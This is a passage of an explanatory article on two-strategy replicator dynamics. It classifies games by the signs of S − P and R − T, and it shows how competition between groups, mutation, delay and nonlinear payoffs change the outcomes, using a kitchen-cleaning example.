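# The four outcomes of two-strategy replicator dynamics, and what happens to them when groups compete

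## Payoffs, replicator dynamics and groups

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else is doing. Classical game theory, which John von Neumann founded in the 1920s, asks what a rational player would choose. In the 1970s John Maynard Smith and George Price brought game theory into biology by treating payoffs as reproductive success, so that players do not have to reason. Successful strategies become more common and unsuccessful ones rarer, as *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) points out.

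The simplest case has two strategies, cooperation and defection, and four typical outcomes: defection takes over, cooperation takes over, the two coexist, or either can take over, depending on the starting mix. These outcomes hold for a single large population in which anyone may meet anyone. But many real populations consist of groups, and a group with many cooperators often does better than a group with few. Competition between groups can then change the outcome, to an extent that depends on the game.

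### The payoff matrix

Two people share a kitchen. Each can clean it (cooperate, C) or leave it to the other (defect, D). Four numbers describe what one of them gets:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | S |
| Defect | T | P |

Suppose the reward R is 3, the sucker's payoff S is 0, the temptation T is 5 and the punishment P is 1. Someone whose flatmate cleans gets 5 by doing nothing and 3 by helping. Someone whose flatmate does nothing gets 1 by doing nothing too and 0 by cleaning alone. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because doing nothing gives the higher payoff either way, yet both flatmates get more if they both clean (3 each) than if neither does (1 each).

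Small changes to the story give the other three classes. If a dirty kitchen is unpleasant enough, cleaning alone is better than living in the mess (S rises to 2), and the game becomes Hawk-Dove. If the job takes two people, the game is a Stag Hunt, because someone who shirks while the other cleans gets a half-clean kitchen worth 2, less than the 3 from helping, and a lone cleaner still gets 0. If a lone cleaner also achieves something worthwhile (T = 2, S = 1.5), cleaning is the better choice whatever the other person does, and the game is a Prisoner's Delight.

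In a large population a fraction x of the individuals cooperate. If everyone meets everyone else equally often, a cooperator and a defector earn on average

π_C(x) = Rx + S(1 − x)

π_D(x) = Tx + P(1 − x)

The difference between the two is the cooperator advantage, (S − P)(1 − x) + (R − T)x. For the four games, all with R = 3 and P = 1, it comes to:

| Game | T | S | Cooperator advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
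| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 0 | −1 − x |
| Hawk-Dove game | 5 | 2 | 1 − 3x |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | −1 + 2x |
| Prisoner's Delight | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.5x |

### From payoffs to the replicator equation

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, used payoffs to model how a population changes over time. They assumed that each individual keeps one strategy for life, that its offspring use the same strategy, and that each type's per-capita growth rate equals its payoff. If n_C is the number of cooperators, then dn_C/dt = n_C π_C, and likewise for defectors. The whole population's per-capita growth rate is the average payoff, G(x) = xπ_C + (1 − x)π_D.

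The fraction of cooperators is n_C divided by the total. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its top minus that of its bottom, so

dx/dt = x(π_C − G)

Substituting the expression for G turns π_C − G into (1 − x)(π_C − π_D), and the result is the replicator equation for two strategies:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

The last factor, the cooperator advantage, sets the direction of change, and x(1 − x) affects only the speed. The value of x(1 − x) is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when one type is missing, because a type with no members has no offspring. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an evenly split population has dx/dt = 0.25 × (−1.5) = −0.375.

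The replicator equation depends only on differences between payoffs, so adding the same constant to every payoff earned against a given opponent leaves it unchanged, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) note in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. For instance, adding 10 to both R and T raises the payoff of everyone who meets a cooperator but doesn't affect which strategy spreads. It does raise the average payoff more in groups with more cooperators, which matters when groups compete.

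Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation into game theory, and a 1983 paper gave it its present name. Equations of the same form were already in use outside game theory. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) traces one line of them back to Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, who were modelling how molecules copied themselves before the first cells existed.

The replicator equation can also describe how people pick up habits, techniques and norms from one another, without births or deaths. Suppose that now and then an individual picks another at random and compares payoffs. If the other earns more, the individual copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Pairs with different strategies come up in proportion to x(1 − x), and the net rate of switching to C within them is proportional to π_C − π_D, so the same equation results,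 up to a constant factor in speed. If people instead copy anyone who earns more, however slightly, the speed no longer follows the replicator equation, but with two strategies the direction of change stays the same at every x.

### Equilibrium, stability and basins of attraction

With two strategies, one number describes the population: the fraction x who cooperate, which ranges from 0 (all defectors) to 1 (all cooperators). An equilibrium is a value of x that stays constant once the population reaches it. The two ends are always equilibria, since neither reproduction nor imitation can bring back a type that has died out. There may be a third equilibrium between them, at the mix x_eq where cooperators and defectors earn the same payoff.

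An equilibrium matters in practice only if the population returns to it after a disturbance. Taylor and Jonker call an equilibrium stable when every population that starts near it moves towards it. Hofbauer and Sigmund split this into two requirements: a nearby population must stay nearby, and it must eventually return to the equilibrium. When R = T and S = P, only the first requirement is met. Both strategies then always earn the same, so every mix is an equilibrium and a disturbed population stays where the disturbance left it.

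The stability of an interior equilibrium depends on the sign of the cooperator advantage on either side of it. In the Hawk-Dove game the advantage is 1 − 3x, which is zero at x_eq = 1/3. It is +0.4 at x = 0.2, so cooperators increase, and −0.5 at x = 0.5, so they decrease. The population moves towards 1/3 from both sides, so this equilibrium is stable. In the Stag Hunt the advantage is −1 + 2x, which is negative below x_eq = 1/2 and positive above it. A population that starts at 0.4 moves to all defectors, and one that starts at 0.6 moves to all cooperators. A population stays at 1/2 only if it starts exactly there.

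An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population ends up there. In this Stag Hunt, the basins of all-cooperation and all-defection each cover half the line. If T rises from 2 to 2.5, x_eq moves to 2/3 and all-defection has the larger basin. A population of defectors then recovers from larger disturbances than a population of cooperators does, even though the cooperators still earn three times as much.

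All of this assumes a population so large that chance averages out, and one with no internal structure.

### Selection within groups and between them

A group-structured population consists of many groups whose members interact mainly within their own group. Groups differ in their share of cooperators. They also differ in how much they contribute to the whole population, because a successful group has more offspring, splits more often, or takes over other groups' territory.

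The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses vervet monkeys to illustrate the conflict. A monkey that calls out when it sees a predator draws attention to itself, so silent monkeys have the advantage within a troop. But a troop with many callers survives better than one with few. The idea goes back to Charles Darwin, who suggested in 1871 that tribes whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves would defeat other tribes.

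An example using the Prisoner's Dilemma above shows how the two effects combine. Two groups have 100 members each, one with 90 cooperators and the other with 10. Every individual plays within its own group, leaves as many offspring as its average payoff, and dies.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors at the start | 90 and 10 | 10 and 90 | 100 and 100 |
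| Payoff of a cooperator | 2.7 | 0.3 | |
| Payoff of a defector | 4.6 | 1.4 | |
| Average payoff in the group | 2.89 | 1.29 | 2.09 |
| Cooperators and defectors among the offspring | 243 and 46 | 3 and 126 | 246 and 172 |
| Share of cooperators, before and after | 0.90, 0.84 | 0.10, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.59 |

Defectors earn more than cooperators in both groups, so the share of cooperators falls in each. The overall share rises because the first group has more than twice as many offspring as the second, and most of them are cooperators. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In a single population of 200 with the same overall mix, the share of cooperators would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.33.

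Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, give the bookkeeping for groups that start at equal size. Write p for a group's share of cooperators, w for its growth and Δp for the change in its share, and let angle brackets mean the average over groups. Then

⟨w⟩ × (change in the overall share) = cov(w, p) + ⟨wΔp⟩

The covariance measures selection between groups and is positive when groups with more cooperators grow more. The second term measures selection within groups. In the table the two are 0.32 and −0.135, so cooperation gains. With groups of 80 and 20 cooperators instead of 90 and 10, they are 0.18 and −0.24, and cooperators' overall share falls to 0.47. The game is the same in both cases, but the groups differ less from each other in the second. *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (Wilson and Wilson, 2008) also describes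 total evolutionary change as the sum of two vectors that often point in different directions.

The gain in the table does not last if the groups are left alone. With the same rule and no mixing, the overall share of cooperators reaches 0.64 in the second generation, then falls to 0.59, then to 0.47, and then towards zero. By then the second group contributes almost nothing, and the first is filling up with defectors. Richard Dawkins called this "subversion from within". Cooperation can survive it only if something keeps producing new groups with many cooperators. Groups may dissolve and re-form each generation, or they may last and reproduce as wholes. The two cases need different mathematics.

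Chuang and colleagues also produced the effect in living cells. They engineered one strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to release a molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in any cell it reaches, and a second strain that benefits from the molecule without making it. Non-producers grew faster than producers in mixed cultures, but cultures that began with more producers grew larger in the presence of the antibiotic. When the researchers pooled ten mixed cultures, the overall share of producers rose, by about 0.1 on average in the 19 trials in which they measured it. The timing of the pooling mattered, because cultures left to grow until they stopped would all have reached similar sizes.

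That result shows the effect is possible in groups that the researchers composed by hand. It is less clear how often groups in nature differ enough to produce it. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* discusses the *E. coli* result alongside work by Penn and colleagues, who looked for the same effect in small colonies of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and found no evidence of it.

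Biologists have argued about the importance of selection between groups since the 1960s, when George Williams and Maynard Smith persuaded most of the field that it is nearly always too weak to matter. One reason was that individuals turn over much faster than groups do. Wilson and Wilson think this conclusion was premature and want the strength of selection within and between groups worked out case by case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the newer theories of group selection are mathematically equivalent, in most if not all cases, to kin selection, the theory that altruism spreads by helping relatives. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to describe a process that both sides accept. Under either description, the model has to include the relative strength of selection between groups as a quantity that can be large or small.

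### What the class of a game leaves open

When selection acts on groups as well as on individuals, competition between groups may change the outcome of each of the four classes, depending on how strong it is. Cooney (2019), in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas*, describes a tension between dynamics inside each group, which lead to the stable equilibria of the replicator equation, and competition between groups, which favours whatever mix of strategies has the highest average payoff. The class of the game determines those equilibria but not which mix has the highest average payoff.

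Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection* quotes a rule of thumb from Wilson and Wilson: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." Both statements hold in the table of two groups. The first fails in the Prisoner's Delight, where cooperators earn more than defectors in every mixed group. The second can fail even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If T rises from 5 to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a group with 80 per cent cooperators now averages 3.08 per member, while a group of only cooperators averages 3. The mixed group does better because its few defectors gain more than the cooperators around them lose.

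Alexiou and Cooney (2024), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, point out that games of one class can have group payoffs of different shapes. Games of different classes can also have the same group payoffs. An encounter between a cooperator and a defector brings the group S + T in total, which is 7 both in the altered Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Hawk-Dove game with T = 5 and S = 2. The two games also have the same R and the same P, so the average payoff of a group is the same in both at every mix of cooperators and defectors. Yet within a single group, cooperators die out in the first game and settle at one third of the population in the second.

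## Classifying a game from its four payoffs

Within a single population, the cooperator advantage, (S − P)(1 − x) + (R − T)x, alone determines the direction of change. It is linear in x, going from S − P when everyone defects (x = 0) to R − T when everyone cooperates (x = 1), so the signs of these two numbers are enough to classify the game.

The sign of S − P determines whether cooperators can invade a population of defectors. A few cooperators among many defectors meet almost only defectors, so they earn about S each, while the defectors earn about P. If S > P, the cooperators increase. The sign of R − T determines whether a population of cooperators can resist defectors. A rare defector among cooperators earns about T, while the cooperators earn about R, so defectors die out if R > T and spread if T > R. Each comparison is between the two strategies' payoffs against the same opponent.

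| S − P | R − T | Class | Running example | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | Defection dominance | Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 and −2 |
| positive | negative | Coexistence | Hawk-Dove game | 1 and −2 |
| negative | positive | Bistability | Stag Hunt | −1 and 1 |
| positive | positive | Cooperation dominance | Prisoner's Delight | 0.5 and 1 |

If the two signs agree, the line stays on one side of zero and the same strategy earns more at every mix. If they differ, the line crosses zero exactly once, at the interior equilibrium. Setting the cooperator advantage to zero gives (S − P)(1 − x) = (T − R)x, and therefore

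x_eq = (S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R))

The formula gives 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 for the Hawk-Dove game and −1/(−1 − 1) = 1/2 for the Stag Hunt. For the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Prisoner's Delight it gives −1, which is not a possible fraction of cooperators.

The equilibrium is stable if S − P is positive and unstable if it is negative. The value of x_eq alone does not determine stability. A Hawk-Dove game with T = 4 and S = 2 has x_eq = 1/2, as the Stag Hunt does, but a disturbed population returns to 1/2 in the Hawk-Dove game and moves away from it in the Stag Hunt.

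In the diagram below, filled circles are stable equilibria, open circles are unstable ones, and arrows show the direction of change.

```
                      x = 0                   x = 1
                      all defect      all cooperate

Prisoner's Dilemma    ●-----<-----<-----<-----○
Hawk-Dove game        ○--->---●-------<-------○
Stag Hunt             ●-----<-----○----->-----●
Prisoner's Delight    ○----->----->----->-----●
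```

If R = 3 and P = 1 are fixed, each game is a point on a plane with T on one axis and S on the other. The lines T = 3 and S = 1 divide the plane into four regions, one for each class.

```
  S
  |                          |
  |  COOPERATION DOMINANCE   |  COEXISTENCE
  |  Prisoner's Delight      |  Hawk-Dove game
  |  (T = 2, S = 1.5)        |  (T = 5, S = 2)
  |                          |
1 +--------------------------+-------------------------
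  |                          |
  |  BISTABILITY             |  DEFECTION DOMINANCE
  |  Stag Hunt               |  Prisoner's Dilemma
  |  (T = 2, S = 0)          |  (T = 5, S = 0)
  |                          |
  +--------------------------+------------------------- T
                             3
```

Many papers draw this map with R = 1 and P = 0. Subtracting 1 from every payoff and dividing by 2 converts the running games to this scale. The Hawk-Dove game then has T = 2 and S = 0.5, and the formula shortens to x_eq = S/(S + T − 1), which is still 1/3. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, used this map to compare simulations with the replicator equation. When everyone could meet everyone and individuals copied others with higher payoffs in proportion to the difference in payoff, the simulated populations reached the states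 the equation predicts. The result depended on the starting mix only in the Stag Hunt region.

### Why there are four, and what happens on the borders

Cooney calls the four outcomes generic. Each class fills a region of the map, so a small enough change in the payoffs leaves a game in its class. A game lies on a border only if S = P or R = T exactly, and almost any change in the payoffs breaks that equality. Hofbauer and Sigmund count three outcomes because they treat dominance by either strategy as one case.

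On a border, one of the two numbers is zero and the other decides the outcome at both ends. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, prove a general version of this rule for games with any number of players. For two players it gives the following results:

| Border | Between | Cooperator advantage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
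| S = P, T > R | Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove | −(T − R)x | Defection takes over |
| S = P, T < R | Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight | (R − T)x | Cooperation takes over |
| R = T, S < P | Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt | −(P − S)(1 − x) | Defection takes over |
| R = T, S > P | Hawk-Dove and Prisoner's Delight | (S − P)(1 − x) | Cooperation takes over |

One strategy takes over on every border between game classes because the interior equilibrium has reached x = 0 or x = 1. In the Hawk-Dove game, lowering S from 2 to 1.1 reduces x_eq from 0.33 to 0.05, and at S = 1 the equilibrium merges with the all-defector state.

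The population changes much more slowly near all cooperators or all defectors if the advantage vanishes there. In the replicator equation, a constant advantage of 1 for cooperators multiplies the ratio of cooperators to defectors by about 2.7 per unit of time. In the Prisoner's Delight, cooperators need about 8 units to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 50 per cent. If S falls to 1, which puts the game on the border with the Stag Hunt, they need about 103 units.

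Some well-known results come from games close to the border between two classes. Martin Nowak and Robert May's 1992 simulations of a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma used R = 1, S = 0 and a P very close to 0. Roca and colleagues point out that these payoffs are near the border with the Hawk-Dove game. Cooperators survived in clusters, even though the replicator equation leads to full defection for the same payoffs.

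The game is neutral when S = P and R = T. Traulsen and Hauert consider this case of limited interest for the replicator equation, but they use it as a reference point for finite populations, where in this case only chance changes the mix of strategies.

The number of types of dynamics rises quickly with more strategies. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, give 49 types for three strategies and note that nobody has completed the classification for more than three. Comparing three strategies in pairs may not determine the outcome. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy loses to one of the others, and the population may settle at a mix of all three or cycle, depending on the sizes of the payoffs.

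### Payoff orderings and the names of games

The usual names refer to orderings of the four payoffs, and there are more orderings than classes. Four different payoffs can be ordered in 24 ways. Swapping the values of S and P reverses the sign of S − P without changing R − T, and swapping R and T reverses the sign of R − T without changing S − P, so each of the four classes contains six orderings. Payoffs drawn independently from the same continuous distribution therefore fall into each class with probability 1/4.

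Swapping the names of the two strategies pairs up the 24 payoff orderings, which leaves 12 distinct games. *A Cartography for 2x2 Symmetric Games* places the games on a sphere and also finds 12 kinds when strategy labels are ignored. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) counts 12 symmetric games among the 78 strict two-player games, which also include asymmetric games.

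If cooperation means the strategy that does better when everyone uses it (R > P), the 12 remaining orderings do not divide evenly:

| Class | Orderings with R > P |
|---|---|
| Defection dominance | T > R > P > S (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| Coexistence | T > R > S > P (Hawk-Dove), T > S > R > P (Leader), S > T > R > P (Hero) |
| Bistability | R > T > P > S (Stag Hunt), R > P > T > S (Assurance), R > P > S > T (Coordination) |
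| Cooperation dominance | R > T > S > P (Prisoner's Delight), R > S > T > P, R > S > P > T, S > R > T > P, S > R > P > T |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only ordering in which defection dominates but everyone would get a higher payoff if all cooperated than if all defected. Defection also dominates in Deadlock, T > P > R > S, but there all-defector groups do better than all-cooperator groups. The table omits Deadlock because swapping the strategy names turns it into S > R > P > T, a case of cooperation dominance.

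A game with R = 3, P = 1, T = 6 and S = 4 has the ordering T > S > R > P. Its cooperator advantage is 3 − 6x, so the population settles at one half, much as it settles at one third in the Hawk-Dove game. But in this game a cooperator earns more from meeting a defector than from meeting another cooperator, and the pair does best when its members act differently. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) puts games in which T and S both exceed R and P in a separate category, Anti-Coordination. The distinction doesn't change a game's class within one population, but it matters when groups compete.

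### Changes that keep the class

Adding a constant to both payoffs earned against the same opponent leaves the replicator equation unchanged, so the class and x_eq stay the same. Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number changes only the speed of the dynamics.

The class is also the same under any rule that always increases the strategy with the higher payoff. Traulsen and Hauert describe a "best reply" rule, under which individuals choose the best strategy against the current population, even if nobody uses it any more. With two strategies, this rule moves every mix in the same direction as the replicator dynamics do. But a Hawk-Dove population of only defectors is no longer an equilibrium, because some of them will start cooperating even with no cooperators to copy.

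The two signs also apply to populations of identical individuals. Suppose that everyone cooperates with the same probability x, and that small changes in this probability arise and spread when they increase an individual's payoff. Peña and colleagues show that the same function of x then gives the direction of selection. In the Hawk-Dove game, everyone ends up cooperating a third of the time, instead of a third of the individuals always cooperating.

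Other common rules let individuals copy someone who earns less. Under the Moran rule, an individual adopts a strategy with a probability proportional to its payoff. Under the Fermi rule, it compares itself with one other individual and copies with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference in payoff. Under both rules, the higher-payoff strategy still spreads in a large, well-mixed population, but the strength of selection now depends on the payoff scale. If two individuals earn 3 and 1, the Moran rule gives the first a 75 per cent chance of being the one copied. Adding 10 to both payoffs reduces this to 54 per cent. Under the Fermi rule, adding a constant to all payoffs has no effect, but multiplying them does. Roca and colleagues describe both effects as changes in the intensity of selection.

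### Mutation and delay

If individuals sometimes switch strategy at random, the two ends stop being equilibria and some of the classes can disappear. Mittal, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Delayed Replicator-Mutator Equation*, study this for all four classes, and their Stag Hunt has exactly the payoffs of the running example. If each adult switches strategy at a rate μ, the equation becomes

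dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1) − μ(2x − 1) = (2x − 1)(x(1 − x) − μ)

There are equilibria at x = 1/2 and wherever x(1 − x) = μ. For μ = 0.21 these are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The population still has two stable states, 0.3 and 0.7, but neither is pure. As μ rises they move closer together, and at μ = 1/4 they meet at 1/2. Above that rate, 1/2 is the only equilibrium and is stable, so the starting mix no longer matters. Errors in reproduction have a similar effect. In the same game, only the mixed state at 1/2 remains if offspring differ from their parents more than about 13 per cent of the time.

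In the Prisoner's Dilemma, random switching keeps producing cooperators as fast as selection removes them. At μ = 0.1, the running example settles at about 8 per cent cooperators. Observers who saw only this stable mix could not tell it apart from the coexistence in the Hawk-Dove game, even though defectors always earn more in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Delay affects coexistence in particular. Mittal and colleagues review earlier work in which individuals respond to old information about the population. The mixed equilibrium is stable if the delay is short, but the population oscillates if it is long. In the running Hawk-Dove game, the longest delay that preserves stability is 3π/4, or about 2.4 units of time. With a longer delay, cooperators keep increasing well past their equilibrium share of one third, because individuals are still responding to a time when cooperators were rarer.

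### Large steps

The replicator equation describes continuous change, but real populations may change in rounds, as when a whole generation reproduces or many people revise their choices at once. A population that changes in rounds can jump past its equilibrium.

*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three step-by-step rules that all lead to the replicator equation when the steps are small. It applies them to coexistence games with a step size δ, which measures how much happens in one round.

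In the biological rule, each type multiplies by an amount that depends on its payoff. The population converges to x_eq for every step size, because a larger share of cooperators in one round always leads to a larger share in the next. A population that starts below x_eq therefore approaches it without overshooting. The offspring-counting rule used earlier for two groups of 100 behaves the same way.

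Their second rule is imitation in proportion to the payoff difference. The update is

x_next = x + δx(1 − x)(cooperator advantage)

and the equilibrium is stable as long as

δ(S − P)(T − R) / ((S − P) + (T − R)) < 2

In a Hawk-Dove game with T = 4 and S = 2, for which x_eq = 1/2, the limit is δ = 4. At δ = 5 the population alternates between 28 and 72 per cent cooperators. When 28 per cent cooperate, cooperation has the higher payoff, and 62 per cent of the defectors switch in the same round. This overshoots the equilibrium, and the next round reverses the change. If x_eq lies between about 0.44 and 0.56, still larger steps lead to chaos, in which populations with nearly the same starting mix repeatedly drift apart and come together again. If x_eq is at most 1/3 or at least 2/3, imitation converges for every step size that keeps x between 0 and 1. The running Hawk-Dove game is just inside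 this range.

The third rule, exponential weights, comes from machine learning and multiplies each strategy's share by an exponential function of its payoff. Its stability limit is the same as for imitation, but the step has no upper bound, so the running Hawk-Dove example loses its stable mix once δ exceeds 3 and becomes chaotic for large enough steps.

These effects occur only under strong selection. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time* (Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez, 2011) uses the imitation formula with δ = 1, R = 1 and P = 0. For T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1, the range most studies cover, the outcomes are the same as in continuous time. All four running games fall in this range after rescaling. Cycles and chaos appear only for larger payoffs.

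### Payoffs that are not linear in x

The two-sign test relies on the payoff difference between the strategies changing linearly with their frequency, which follows from interactions in pairs. Many forms of cooperation involve more than two people, and the benefit may depend on how many take part. For example, a hunt may fail with two hunters and succeed with three.

In a random group of five, each member can contribute at a cost of 0.2. If at least m members contribute, all five receive 1. Contributing changes the result only when exactly m − 1 of the other four contribute, so the cooperator advantage is the probability of that event minus 0.2.

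| Contributors needed | Cooperator advantage | Interior equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − x)⁴ − 0.2 | 0.33, stable |
| 3 | 6x²(1 − x)² − 0.2 | 0.24, unstable, and 0.76, stable |
| 5 | x⁴ − 0.2 | 0.67, unstable |

The games with thresholds of one and five behave like the Hawk-Dove game and the Stag Hunt. With a threshold of three, the advantage of cooperating is −0.2 at both ends, which in a two-person game would mean that defection dominates, but it is positive in the middle. A population that starts with more than 24 per cent cooperators moves to 76 per cent, and one that starts below 24 per cent ends up with none. If the cost exceeds 0.375, the advantage is negative everywhere and defection takes over from any starting point.

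Peña and colleagues give a test for such games. It uses a list of signs showing, for each possible number of cooperators among the other members, whether switching to cooperation would raise (+) or lower (−) a player's payoff. The first and last signs still determine the stability of all-defection and all-cooperation. The number of interior equilibria equals the number of sign changes or is smaller by an even number. With at most one sign change, the game has one of the four familiar outcomes. The list for a threshold of three is − − + − −, which has two sign changes, so there may be two interior equilibria or none.

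Even without a threshold, coexistence is possible if each further contributor adds less to the benefit than the one before, and the game may be bistable if each adds more. If every contributor adds the same amount, the cooperator advantage does not depend on x, so one strategy always dominates.

Boza and Számadó (2010), in *Beneficial laggards*, applied a threshold game to animals such as lions, which need several hunters to surround large prey. Their simulations of groups of five, with selection only between individuals, matched the calculated equilibria, with a stable mix of cooperators and defectors, an unstable mix with fewer cooperators, and a sudden collapse to no cooperation above a critical cost. Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual rise in the chance of success hardly changed the critical cost over a wide range of steepness, except when the hunt needed every member. *Emergence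 of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) finds a similar pair of equilibria in populations that play two-person and three-person games at the same time. These equilibria also merge and vanish as the payoffs change.

Payoffs may also depend on the past. *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics* treats the benefit of cooperation as a stock, e, which cooperators build up and which decays over time. With R = 1 and P = 0, the cooperator advantage is S + e(1 − T − S), where e replaces x and, unlike x, can rise above 1. For S = 0.5 and T = 0.9, cooperators earn more than defectors at every mix in the ordinary game. With a stock, defectors earn more once e exceeds 1.25, because they benefit from what cooperators have already produced.

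### Common mistakes

The outcome depends on how much a player would earn with each strategy against the same opponent, not on which of the two players in an encounter earns more. T is greater than S in all four running games, so a defector always earns more than the cooperator it meets, yet cooperators take over in the Prisoner's Delight.

The average payoff does not indicate a game's class either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the average falls from 3 to 1 as defection spreads, and the replicator equation does not prevent this. The average can also fall while cooperation spreads. With R = 3, S = 6, T = 2 and P = 1, cooperation dominates, yet the average payoff peaks at 3.25 when three quarters of the population cooperate and drops to 3 when everyone does.

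Authors use the names of these games differently. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* uses the name Harmony for the ordering R > S > T > P, while other authors use it for the Prisoner's Delight, R > T > S > P. Mittal and colleagues call every game with T > R and S > P a Snowdrift game, including Leader and Hero. Cooney uses Snowdrift's other name, Hawk-Dove, for only one ordering.

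The ordering of the payoffs does not determine where the equilibrium lies. The payoffs R = 3, T = 2.9, P = 1 and S = 0 make a Stag Hunt, as do R = 3, T = 1.5, P = 1 and S = 0.5. Cooperation takes over from any starting frequency above about 91 per cent in the first game and above 25 per cent in the second.

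## Finding the mix of members that earns a group the most

A game's class gives the direction of selection within a group. Whether the group gains or loses as its mix of members changes depends on its average payoff, G(x), which is calculated from the same four payoffs.

Suppose that the members of a large group meet at random and a fraction x of them cooperate. Then x² of all encounters are between two cooperators, (1 − x)² are between two defectors, and the remaining 2x(1 − x) are mixed. Each member of a cooperating pair earns R and each member of a defecting pair earns P. The two members of a mixed pair earn S + T together, or half of that each on average. This gives

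G(x) = x²R + x(1 − x)(S + T) + (1 − x)²P

and, after collecting the powers of x,

G(x) = P + (S + T − 2P)x + (R − S − T + P)x²

S and T appear only as a sum, which is why the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7 and S = 0 has the same G as the running Hawk-Dove game. For the four running games:

| Game | T | S | S + T | G(x) | Group optimum x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 + 3x − x² | 1 |
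| Hawk-Dove game | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 + 5x − 3x² | 5/6 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 + 2x² | 1 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 + 1.5x + 0.5x² | 1 |

### A mixed pair against two cooperators

In a group where everyone cooperates, each encounter earns its two members a total of 2R. If one member switches to defection, each of its encounters earns S + T instead, and all other encounters stay the same. The switch therefore raises the group's average payoff if S + T is greater than 2R. With R = 3, S = 0 and T = 7, the defector gains 4 per encounter and its partner loses 3, so the group gains 1. If T is 5 instead, the defector gains only 2 and the group loses 1.

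This comparison is enough to locate the optimum in any game with R > P. The slope of G changes at a constant rate, from S + T − 2P at x = 0 to 2R − (S + T) at x = 1. If the slope at x = 1 is zero or positive, G either rises all the way or falls first and then rises to R, which is higher than its starting value P. Either way, x* = 1. If the slope at x = 1 is negative, G peaks earlier, where its slope is zero:

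x* = (S + T − 2P) / (2(S + T − R − P))

For S + T = 7 this gives x* = 5/(2 × 3) = 5/6, where the average payoff is 3.08. Of every 36 encounters in such a group, 25 are between cooperators, 10 are mixed and one is between defectors. More defectors would mean more mixed encounters, which earn the most, but also more encounters between two defectors, which earn the least. In a group that is half defectors, a quarter of the encounters are between two defectors, who earn only 1 each, and the average drops to 2.75. As S + T grows, x* falls towards 1/2 but never reaches it.

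The formula assumes a large group. Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, also gives the average payoff for a group of any size. Because nobody plays against themselves, mixed encounters are more frequent in small groups for the same share of cooperators, so small groups do best with a slightly larger share of defectors. For S + T = 7, the best number of cooperators is 1 in a group of 2, 8 in a group of 10, and 83 in a group of 100. The paper also mentions an experiment in which yeast groups grew best with some cheats among them.

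Classical game theory uses the same test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls a Prisoner's Dilemma pure if R is at least half of T + S. In an impure one, two players can both do better than they would by always cooperating. If T = 7 and S = 0 and each independently cooperates with probability 5/6, both expect 3.08. If they could coordinate so that exactly one defects each time and they share the two roles equally, both would expect 3.5. Players who meet at random in a group can't coordinate this way.

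*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) excludes impure games by including 2R > T + S in its definition of a social dilemma, so the running Hawk-Dove example would not qualify. Cooney's wider definition requires R > P and at least one of T > R, P > S and T > S.

The test can also be stated in terms of costs and benefits. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a cooperator gives its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself, and two cooperators together produce an extra d, which may be negative. When this game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a mixed group does best if d is below −(b − c)/2. The running example has b = 4, c = 1 and d = −1, which is above the limit of −1.5. Raising T to 7 while R stays at 3 makes b = 6 and d = −3, which is below the new limit of −2.5. The two flatmates who clean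 their kitchen together then largely duplicate each other's work.

### The group optimum in each class

A Prisoner's Dilemma can have a group payoff of almost any shape. Cooney distinguishes five cases. With R = 3 and P = 1, they depend on S + T as follows:

| S + T | Group payoff as cooperators increase | Example | G(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
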